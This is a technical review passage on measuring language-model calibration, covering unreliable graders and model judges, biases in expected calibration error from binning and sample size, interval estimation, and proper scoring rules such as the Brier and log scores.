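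Four people checked each of 450 answers to find out which automatic graders to trust. The model judges agreed best with these people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Agreement for the F1 score and for one embedding grader depended heavily on the threshold, and some thresholds gave no agreement beyond chance. The best threshold differed between question sets. Earlier studies had used ROUGE-L thresholds anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

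This supports using model judges for short factual answers, but the human check was narrow. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, and one of the two judges was a larger Qwen2.5 model. The annotators had to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether an answer was equivalent to the key, so their agreement with a judge shows that the judge matches answers to keys well, even where the key is wrong or incomplete.

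### The BLEU case

Overlap scores can greatly understate a model's accuracy. Abbasli and colleagues set a BLEU threshold of 0.3, but GPT-4's average score on trivia questions was only 0.05 when it wrote out its reasoning. With that average, at most about 17% of its answers would count as correct, although GPT-4 usually answers these questions correctly.

Newer models had the same problem. With written reasoning, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.44 to 0.01 for DeepSeek-R1. The average for a small Mistral model, whose answers were concise, rose from 0.23 to 0.31.

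Abbasli and colleagues conclude that models which reason step by step tend to be better calibrated. On the trivia questions, reasoning reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.090 to 0.027 but raised GPT-4's from 0.101 to 0.217. Because the labels depend so much on the length of the text, neither change is good evidence about calibration. They also compared exact match, but that fails on long answers too.

The remedy is to grade only the final answer, not the reasoning. Müller and colleagues did this for long scientific answers. On arithmetic questions, they used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each response, so they could compare it with the answer key without a similarity score.

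### What random errors do

Santilli and colleagues write that if grading errors are unrelated to confidence, the measured AUROC is "noisy but *unbiased*". Yet they add that scores can move toward 0.5, and their appendix derives this shift. In the statistical sense of the word, that is a bias. Let r be the share of accepted answers that are really correct, and s the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

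measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (r + s − 1)

Grading more answers does not remove this error. But the derivation shows that random errors preserve the expected ranking of several confidence methods on the same answers, as long as r + s is greater than 1.

Rankings of different models can still change, because r and s depend on each model's accuracy. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and two models both have a true AUROC of 0.80. If one model is right half the time, r and s are both 0.9 and its measured AUROC is 0.74. If the other is right 90% of the time, half of the answers the grader rejects are really correct, and its measured AUROC is 0.65. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula in which the factor is 1 − 2p for an error rate of p.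 This formula holds only when half of the answers are correct, so it gives the correct measured AUROC for the first model but not the second.

Calibration scores are more vulnerable than the AUROC. Even errors unrelated to confidence can change which method has the lowest ECE or Brier score, because a grader that rejects too many correct answers rewards low confidence. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, show this for the Brier score. When a grader gives an answer the label L instead of the true label Y, the difference between the squared errors of two methods, A and B, changes by

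−2 × (confidence of A − confidence of B) × (L − Y)

In one case, the model gave a correct answer with a confidence of 1.00, which recalibration lowered to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong. The formula gives −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, a large shift in favor of the recalibrated confidence, although the original was better.

Feng and colleagues tested exact-match grading on 141 answers from two models. It rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. They then used the exact-match labels to fit and choose corrections to the models' stated confidence. The corrections improved the Brier score by 0.239 when it was computed with exact-match labels, but worsened it by 0.103 when it was computed with human labels. With the corrections, a system that showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would withhold 57 more correct answers and only eight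 more wrong ones per 100 answers. In a repeat with new questions, the score worsened by just 0.017, which could be due to chance, so it is less certain that the corrections do harm than that exact match rejects correct answers.

### Weaknesses of model judges

Feng and colleagues also compared nine graders on 384 short answers that people had checked against outside sources. The table shows five of the graders. An error of 0.20 on correct answers means that the grader gave those answers an average score of 0.80 instead of 1.

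| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Accepts any answer that contains the key | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BEM, a model trained to compare answers | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Model judge with a right-or-wrong verdict | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Many of the judge's errors came from gaps in the answer key. Feng and colleagues' FactForm reduces these errors by consulting Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the key. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer cannot influence the evidence. However, the ordinary judge did better on answers that the dataset's labels marked as correct, and FactForm's advantage in average error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra did the grading.

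A judge can also share the tested model's misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The paper also used some models' answers as the key for grading the others, which inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. A real answer key limits the problem, but a judge may still grade by its own answer when the key is unclear. If it marks a confident mistake as correct because it shares the misconception, the test understates the model's overconfidence.

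Adding a second judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models made nearly all the same confident errors as Jev, a different kind of model built to make decisions. That study concerned grading against a rubric, where unstated conventions may mislead every judge in the same way.

An automatic grader's verdict can depend on how confidently an answer is worded. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then accepted 73.7% of one set of correct answers, down from 92.7%. It also accepted fewer wrong answers, 11.4% instead of 17.9%. Human graders were about equally accurate with and without the added phrases.

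At these rates, if a model is right half the time at confidence 0.5, GPT-4o's verdicts would give it a measured accuracy of 55% when its answers contain no hedges and 43% when they do. The same model would look slightly underconfident without hedges and overconfident with them. A judge that penalizes hedging also makes hedging look like a better predictor of mistakes, just as an overlap score does for length.

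Newer judges have improved in some respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language models from 2026 and found almost no tendency to favor an answer because of its position, but all five still had a bias related to wordiness. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 126 scientific papers in confident and hedged versions, and the wording had a large effect on its reviews under every neutral prompt. The effect on grading may be smaller, because comparing an answer with a key is less subjective than judging a paper, but testers can easily avoid the risk by hiding the hedges from the judge.

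Partly correct answers need their own grading rule. FactForm gives 0.6 to an answer that contains only some of the requested items if its evidence is inconclusive. This number is not the probability that the whole answer is correct, though it may be a sensible grade. If a model names two of three requested authors and gives its list a 10% chance of being complete, a label of 0.6 makes the model look underconfident even though its estimate is good. Letting the judge decline to grade an answer causes another bias. Feng and colleagues examined answers that earlier graders had marked "cannot judge" and found that 79% to 89% of them were correct.

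### Correcting a judge with human labels

Testers can estimate a judge's error rates by having people grade some of the same answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use these rates to make the same correction as for wrong answer keys. In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above. A calibrated model would therefore look underconfident at low confidence (48% measured accuracy at 30% confidence) and overconfident at high confidence (84% measured accuracy at 90% confidence).

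The correction requires many human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. That interval is for a single accuracy figure, and a reliability diagram has one for every bin.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates were measured on answers from a different model than the one being tested. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the correction's divisor, which is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The divisor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the value was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B.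 In mathematics, the values were 0.52 and 0.40. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate model rank higher, with apparent statistical confidence.

A safer method is to correct each confidence bin directly. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of the 1,000 answers in a bin. People grade a random 100 of the 1,000 and accept 90, while the judge accepts 84 of the same 100. Adding this six-point difference to the judge's 84% for the whole bin gives 90%. The estimate is right on average even if the judge's errors depend on length, topic or confidence, because the human sample comes from the same bin. Fiedler tested a refined version, PPI++, which adjusts the weight of the judge's verdicts. In simulations, it remained reliable when the judge treated two models differently.

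The judge may save little human work. If its grades differ from the human labels on 10 of the 100 answers, the standard error in this example is about 3.1 points with the judge, compared with 3.0 from the human labels alone. The judge helps more when accuracy is near 50%, because the standard error from human labels alone would then be 5 points.

### Requirements for the grader

Where possible, a benchmark should use tasks with exact checks, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. For other questions, the grader should see the question, the answer key and the model's final answer, but not the model's name, stated confidence or hedging. The benchmark needs a fixed rule for answers that would change if a hedge were removed, such as "either Marie or Pierre Curie", and another for incomplete answers. The prompt should tell the model what counts as correct.

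To check an automatic grader, people should grade a random sample of each model's answers from every combination of topic and confidence level, without seeing the confidence. With five topics, four confidence levels and 100 answers in each combination, that is 2,000 answers per model. Overall agreement with people is not enough, because a grader can agree with them on 95% of all answers and still reject many correct answers that are long or hedged.

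Testers should choose the graders and thresholds before they see the results, because a later choice could help a favored method. In comparisons by Ielanskyi and colleagues, perplexity, a confidence measure based on average token probability, ranked among the top three methods 12.5% of the time when several judges' grades were averaged. Picking the most favorable grader each time raised this to 44%.

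One recommendation is to calculate the result separately for several judges and prompts, then average. Four judges roughly halved the random variation, and more than about ten brought little further benefit. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. The graders should therefore include one of a different kind, such as recall-based matching, and a sample graded by humans is still necessary. The benchmark should publish the result under each grader next to the average. If the ranking of two models depends on the grader, the test has not established which is better calibrated.

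## Estimating calibration error from a limited number of questions

Even with representative questions and correct labels, the ECE from a finite test is a biased estimate of a model's true calibration error. Binning lowers the estimate because opposite errors inside the same bin cancel, while chance raises it because random deviations in either direction count as error. The two biases rarely balance, and because they depend on the model's confidence values as well as on the test, they can change which of two models looks better calibrated.

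### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.82 and gets 92 right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.88 and gets 78 right. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points in each group. But a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds all 200 answers, with an average confidence of 0.85 and 85% correct, so the ECE is 0.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the error after binning cannot exceed the true error. They also show that, for any choice of bins, the binned error can be 0 when the true error is at least 0.49. They then recalibrated an image classifier's confidence and tested it on 25,000 photographs. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Chance can also cause part of such a rise, because narrower bins contain fewer answers.

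### Chance deviations that never cancel

Consider a perfectly calibrated model that spreads its answers evenly over ten bins of equal width. With 200 questions, each bin has 20 answers. In a bin with average confidence p, the share of correct answers varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/20). The average size of a normally distributed deviation, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. For the bin around 0.85 this gives 0.80 × 0.080, a gap of 6.4 points from chance alone. Averaging over equally full bins gives

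expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × average of √(p(1 − p)) × √(number of bins / number of questions)

For bins centered on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the average of √(p(1 − p)) is 0.397. With 200 questions, the expected ECE is therefore 0.80 × 0.397 × √(10/200), or 0.071. The last column of the table gives the ECE above which chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Questions | Answers per bin | Expected ECE of a calibrated model | ECE it exceeds in only 5% of tests |
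|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.058 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Halving this bias takes four times as many questions, and doubling the number of bins raises it by about 41%. An estimate for a topic with 200 questions has the bias of a 200-question test, however large the whole benchmark is.

The bias also differs between models. A calibrated model that gives all 200 answers a confidence of 0.95 fills only one bin and has an expected ECE of 0.012. For a calibrated model with a constant confidence of 0.6, the expected ECE is 0.028. Both models are as well calibrated as the one that scores 0.071, so a leaderboard of raw ECE values favors models that use few confidence levels. It also tends to favor accurate models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for squared gaps and finds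 that it falls as accuracy rises above 50%.

The bias mostly disappears when a model is badly calibrated. If the true gap in a bin is 20 points and the standard deviation of the measured gap is 8 points, chance almost never reverses the gap's sign, so overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. This bias therefore does not explain calibration errors of 70% on Humanity's Last Exam. It matters when testers compare well-calibrated models or check whether a recalibrated model still has any error.

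### How many bins, and where

Using fewer bins hides more of the calibration error, while using more bins adds more chance error. Hanada and Futami show that, if the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence, the number of equal-width bins should grow with the cube root of the number of questions. A test with eight times as many questions should therefore use twice as many bins, which halves the error bound. This rule gives only the growth rate, so it can't be used to calculate how many bins a test with 1,000 questions needs. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) points out that earlier analyses had dealt only with the chance part of the bias.

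Most papers use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. If a model is usually confident, most of its answers fall into the top bin or two. Equal-size bins instead hold the same number of answers each. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared the two in simulations of ten image classifiers, where they knew the true error. Every binned estimator they tried was less biased with equal-size bins.

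They also propose ECE-sweep, a way to choose the number of equal-size bins. It starts with two bins and adds more as long as the share of correct answers never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its measurements of language models. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is not always true of these models, as o3's results on Humanity's Last Exam showed. If a model spread its confidence evenly from 0 to 100% and had an accuracy of 20% at every level, the true error would be 0.34, but the sweep would often stop at one or two bins, giving an estimate of only 0.30.

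The choice of bins can change a study's conclusions. Roelofs and colleagues compared choices of recalibration method for ten image classifiers. The choice based on the standard ECE matched the choice based on their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and the choice based on ECE-sweep matched it for seven. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) ranked ten image models by many variants of the calibration error. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.43 to 0.62 on one dataset and 0.11 to 0.35 on another.

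Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, which estimates confidence from a language model's internal activity, on their 842 questions. Stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE than the probe with 15 bins (0.037 against 0.050), but the two were almost equal with ten bins (0.033 and 0.034). By the formula above, a calibrated model would have an expected ECE of 0.034 if it spread 842 answers evenly over ten bins, or 0.024 if it used only the lower five. Much of both ten-bin results could therefore be due to chance.

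### Confidence on a few round numbers

Bins are harder to choose for stated confidence because models use very few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three question sets. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three most common made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. This value alone contributes about 0.68 × 0.21, or 0.14, to the model's ECE of 0.15.

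With so few values, the ECE can depend on which bin includes a round number that falls on a boundary. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right at a confidence of 0.85 and 80 of 100 right at 0.90. If the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 includes its upper end, both groups fall in it, their errors cancel and the ECE is 0. If 0.90 belongs to the next bin, the ECE is 0.10. Papers often don't report which rule their software uses.

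Dai and Wang calculated the ECE of two models on 1,000 MMLU questions, using different bins for the same answers and stated confidences.

| Model | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-size bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest ECE in every column, but its highest figure is twice its lowest. If one paper tested GPT-5.2 with ten equal-width bins and another tested Llama with ten equal-size bins, Llama would appear slightly better calibrated. The rise from 10 to 20 bins is probably mostly real error that the wider bins hid, because confidences of 95 and 100 share a bin when there are ten but can fall in separate bins when there are 20.

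The lower figures for equal-size bins are not necessarily more accurate, despite the good results with image classifiers. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers across the three sets. A bin meant to hold a tenth of the answers can't fit them all, so the software has to split identical values between bins arbitrarily or let the bins become unequal. Dai and Wang found much smaller differences between the two kinds of bins, 0.006 and 0.007, when they asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. However, a new scale changes the models' stated confidence as well as how the tester groups it.

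A simpler solution is to give each common value its own bin, which removes the cancellation for those values. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, recommend this when forecasts can take only a few values, as with Finnish rain forecasts in steps of 10%. Michael and colleagues do this only for a confidence of exactly 1, adding an eleventh bin that separates claims of certainty from answers at 0.95. Testers still need a rule for rare values, such as merging neighbors until each bin has at least 20 answers, and they should choose it before they see the results. A table of the common values, with the number of answers and the share correct at each, would let readers check the calculation.

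Even a precise estimate of ECE can mislead if confidence barely varies, as with the extreme option-letter probabilities of many instruction-tuned models. For this reason, Müller and colleagues show a calibration plot with every ECE. Their plots of option-letter probabilities include the number of answers in each bin, so readers can see when confidence is concentrated in a few bins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that ECE is also a poor incentive for honest reporting, since a constant confidence can bring it to zero.

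### Squared gaps and a correction for chance

The RMS calibration error, which the developers of Humanity's Last Exam report, is

RMS error = √( Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × gap² )

The RMS calibration error suits uses where a few very wrong confidences do the most harm, but it requires choosing bins, as the ECE does, and chance inflates it too. The calibrated model with 200 questions would have an RMS error of about 0.09.

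Squares have the advantage that the chance part has a simple formula, which testers can subtract. Kumar and colleagues study a correction from meteorology:

corrected squared error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × [gap² − share correct × (1 − share correct) / (answers in bin − 1)]

For example, a bin with 20 answers, an average confidence of 0.85 and 18 correct answers has a squared gap of 0.05², or 0.0025. Subtracting the correction, 0.9 × 0.1/19 or 0.0047, gives a contribution of −0.0022. Negative values are necessary to offset the bins in which chance made the gap too large. Over many tests, the estimate for a calibrated model with one confidence value per bin averages zero.

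The correction also reduces the number of questions needed for finer bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a given relative precision, this number grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to its square root with it. Going from 10 bins to 40 would then double the required number of questions instead of quadrupling it. However, the correction doesn't account for errors that cancel inside a bin, and its formula divides by zero if a bin has only one answer. The corrected total can also be negative, in which case it has no real square root. Reporting zero in such cases brings back some upward bias, so a benchmark should publish the corrected squared error itself, with its sign.

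For the ordinary ECE, Kumar and colleagues suggest using simulation to correct the bias. The tester adds random error of the expected size to each bin's observed share of correct answers and recalculates the ECE. After repeating this many times, the tester subtracts the average increase from the original ECE. This correction improved the estimates in their tests on images, but they offer no proof. For a calibrated model, it removes only about 40% of the bias, because the simulation starts from the observed gaps, which already contain chance error. With 200 questions, such a model's expected ECE would fall from 0.07 to about 0.04.

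*V-ECE* (2026) avoids this problem by using separate data to judge the direction of the miscalibration and to measure its size. In a simple version, the tester uses half of the answers to decide at which confidence levels the model is overconfident or underconfident. On the other half, the tester averages confidence minus correctness where the first half indicated overconfidence, and correctness minus confidence elsewhere. The expected result for a calibrated model is exactly zero. If the first half gives the wrong direction for some confidence levels, the estimate is too low, but such mistakes are most likely where the gap between confidence and accuracy is small, so they lower the estimate only slightly. The tester must still choose how to divide the data and how to judge the direction.

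### Smoothing and the distance from calibration

Bin boundaries can make the ECE jump, but it can also jump without bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose its confidence is 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 100% at 0.501 and 0% at 0.499, so the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. With ten equal-width bins, the binned ECE also jumps to 0.499, because the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups. With 15, both groups fall in the same bin and the binned ECE stays at 0. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a full mathematical description of such discontinuities.

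For someone who reads the confidence as "about 50%", nothing has changed. The distance from calibration expresses this. It is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated, which is at most 0.001 here. Błasiok and Nakkiran designed smooth ECE to follow this distance. Each answer contributes its correctness minus its confidence, and a bell curve of width σ spreads the contribution over nearby confidence levels:

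smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ | (1/n) Σ K(t, confidence) × (correctness − confidence) | dt

The sum runs over the n answers, the integral runs over confidence levels t from 0 to 1, and K is the height of the bell curve at t. The curve reflects at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. A wider curve never gives a larger result, so exactly one width σ gives a result equal to σ. That result is the smooth ECE, and the tester doesn't have to choose bins or a width to calculate it.

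Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice its square root. These limits are wide, so a smooth ECE of 0.04 is compatible with any distance from 0.0004 to 0.08. Smoothing also doesn't remove the chance bias, because the formula still takes absolute values. A rough calculation for the calibrated model gives a smooth ECE of about 0.05 with 200 questions and 0.03 with 1,000. Papers need to specify which version of smooth ECE they use, since *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another with a fixed width of 0.01.

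*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the ECE with ten equal-width bins, states that the result depends on the choice of bins, and adds smoothed diagrams. This combination is sensible for token probabilities, which vary continuously. When confidence takes only a few round values, using one bin per value with the squared-error correction gives a result that is easier to interpret.

### Intervals and the calibrated reference

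Many papers use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a calibration error. The tester randomly draws a new set of answers of the same size from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Müller and colleagues do this for their calibration curves and for representative ECE values.

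Resampling fails when the true error is near zero, because every resample adds new chance deviations to those already in the data. For the calibrated model with 200 questions, the observed ECE is about 0.07 and the resampled values average about 0.10, with a typical interval from 0.06 to 0.14, which excludes the true value of zero. An ECE interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. Intervals for the corrected squared error are safer because that estimate can be negative, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) develops one for squared gaps.

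Simulation tests more directly whether the observed error could be due to chance. The tester keeps the model's confidences but simulates the outcomes, marking each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and then calculates the ECE with the same bins. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would score. A tester might report "ECE 0.09; calibrated reference 0.07, with 95% of simulations below 0.10". The observed error is within the range expected by chance, so these 200 questions have not established any miscalibration. The reference depends on how the model spreads its confidence, so each model needs its own.

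Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, tested this with simulated cases whose exact probabilities they knew. They measured the largest calibration gap across about 50 overlapping groups of cases, weighting each gap by the number of cases in the group. Even the exact probabilities had a positive measured error at every sample size.

To compare two models, testers should resample the questions and recalculate both models' calibration errors on each resample, because both models answer the same hard questions. The differences across resamples give an interval for the gap between the models. If the models' calibrated references differ, their raw ECE values are not comparable even with this interval, and the corrected squared error is a better basis for comparison.

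### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Müller and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 250 questions in their arithmetic sets, or 2,500 responses per model and set. If a model misunderstands a question, it will probably get most of the ten wrong. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, a common approximation is

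effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At an assumed correlation of 0.6, the 2,500 responses provide about as much information as 390 independent ones. If a model's ten answers to a question fall in the same bin, the expected ECE of the evenly spread calibrated model is then about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for 2,500 independent answers. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole questions with all their answers. If several questions share a reading passage or template, it should resample the passages or templates. A simulated reference should also reproduce the correlation between outcomes, because simulating them independently would make the reference too low.

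Repeated runs measure the randomness of the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from using a limited set of questions. At the same correlation, five runs on 200 questions give as much information as 294 independent answers, and adding more runs could never raise that number above 333. The spread between runs can be very small while the model's calibration on other questions remains highly uncertain. Dai and colleagues describe the bands around their accuracy results as standard deviations over three runs and warn that they are not confidence intervals, and other benchmarks should be as explicit.

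### How many questions are enough

Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often a test would detect miscalibration if it wrongly flagged only 5% of calibrated models. The test needed more than 10,000 answers to detect an error of two percentage points. With fewer than 500, it could reliably detect only errors above ten points. These figures are for root-mean-square error and confidence spread evenly over the scale, so testing a model that uses only a few confidence values may take fewer answers.

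Overall overconfidence is much easier to measure than calibration error. *ConfidenceBench* reports it as the "calibration gap", which is average confidence minus accuracy. This calculation doesn't use absolute values, so chance does not bias it. For the calibrated model with evenly spread confidence, the gap's 95% margin of error on 1,000 questions is about 2.5 percentage points. A benchmark of that size can show that a model is overconfident by three points on average, but it cannot reliably detect three-point errors that are overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

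## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

Even a perfectly estimated calibration error is not enough to evaluate confidence, because the error can be low when a model's stated confidence leaves out information the model has about individual answers. Proper scoring rules address this problem. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. This matters even when the tested models have no information about the scoring, because developers use the scores to choose models, prompts and training methods, and a rule that favors misreported confidence will lead to choices that favor it too.

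### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, as Brier intended in 1950.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is

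−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at q = p, so the log score is also strictly proper. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007) is the standard account of the theory and covers many other such scores.

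Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome has an expected value of p + (1 − 2p)q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, that is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A model therefore gets the best expected score by reporting full confidence in every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

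The two proper scores differ most in how they treat confident errors:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Reporting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9 raises the expected Brier score by 0.0081, exactly as much as reporting 0.59 when the true probability is 0.5. The expected log score rises about nine times as much in the first case as in the second (0.144 against 0.016). The log score therefore suits uses in which a 1% risk of error and a 10% risk call for very different precautions.

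The log score's infinite penalties are a practical problem because models often state 100% confidence in wrong answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the study by Dai and Wang. Testers can cap confidence at 0.99 or 0.999, but the penalty for a "certain" error is then 4.61 or 6.91, so the result depends on the cap. Errors in the answer key also do more damage under the log score than under the Brier score. If the key marks a correct answer at 0.999 as wrong, that answer adds as much penalty as ten real errors at 0.5. The Brier score is the safer choice for a benchmark with imperfect labels.

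### Calibration error does not reward honesty

A hypothetical model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on each of 100 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 100. It can report these probabilities or report 60% for every question. The calculations in the table use a separate bin for each confidence value.

| Report | ECE with unlimited questions | Expected ECE with 200 questions | Expected Brier score |
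|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 on everything | 0 | 0.022 | 0.24 |

With unlimited questions, the two reports have the same ECE. With 200 questions, the less informative report has a better ECE, because chance deviations partly cancel when all the answers share a bin. The honest report has a clearly better Brier score.

A forecaster that learns the outcomes as it goes can exploit the ECE more directly. Suppose it has stated 0.5 on 100 answers, and 55 of them were right. If it now has ten answers that it knows are wrong, it can state 0.5 on those too. The record at 0.5 becomes 55 out of 110, and the ECE falls to zero. If it had honestly stated 0 on those ten, the ECE would have been about 0.045. Models in an ordinary benchmark get no such feedback, but the example shows that worse forecasts can lower the ECE.

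*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) studies sequential forecasting and proposes a measure based on random subsets of the forecasts, which makes it harder to improve a score through errors that offset each other. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) applies subsampling to a different measure and proves that, under the resulting measure, an honest forecaster comes within a limited factor of the lowest achievable error if the true probabilities vary somewhat randomly. The 2024 paper also explains that proper scores reward honesty perfectly but are not calibration measures, because a calibration measure should approach zero for a forecaster that reports correct probabilities. The Brier score does not approach zero in this case, and is still 0.15 for the honest model in the table.

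*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) removes the incentive to misreport altogether. Its averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1 and divide the answers into those with confidence below it and those at or above it.
2. In each of the two bins, add up confidence minus correctness, and divide by the total number of answers in the test.
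3. Square the two results and add them.
4. Average this sum over all thresholds.

The squares are essential because, for independent outcomes, the variances of the two bins always add up to the same total. Chance therefore contributes the same expected amount wherever the threshold falls, and only a real difference between confidence and probability can raise the expected error. In the example with 200 questions, both reports have an expected ATB of 0.00075, so the uninformative report loses its advantage but is not penalized. ATB could replace the ECE as a measure of calibration, but a test would still need a proper score to reward informative confidence.

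### What the Brier score combines

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published the decomposition of the Brier score that the ten-answer example near the beginning used. Take a group of answers that all have confidence c, of which a share a is correct. Their average squared error is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − A)² + A(1 − A)

Here w is the group's share of all answers and A is the overall accuracy. The first sum is reliability and the second is resolution. The last term, called uncertainty, is the score of a constant forecast equal to A. The formula is exact if every answer in a group has the same confidence, and approximate for wider bins. Chance inflates both reliability and resolution in a small test, but the Brier score itself is a simple average and has no such bias.

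The table adds a third report to the previous example, with confidence ten percentage points too high on every answer:

| Report | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The overconfident report has a much better (lower) Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant because it still separates easy questions from hard ones. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't always mean better calibration.

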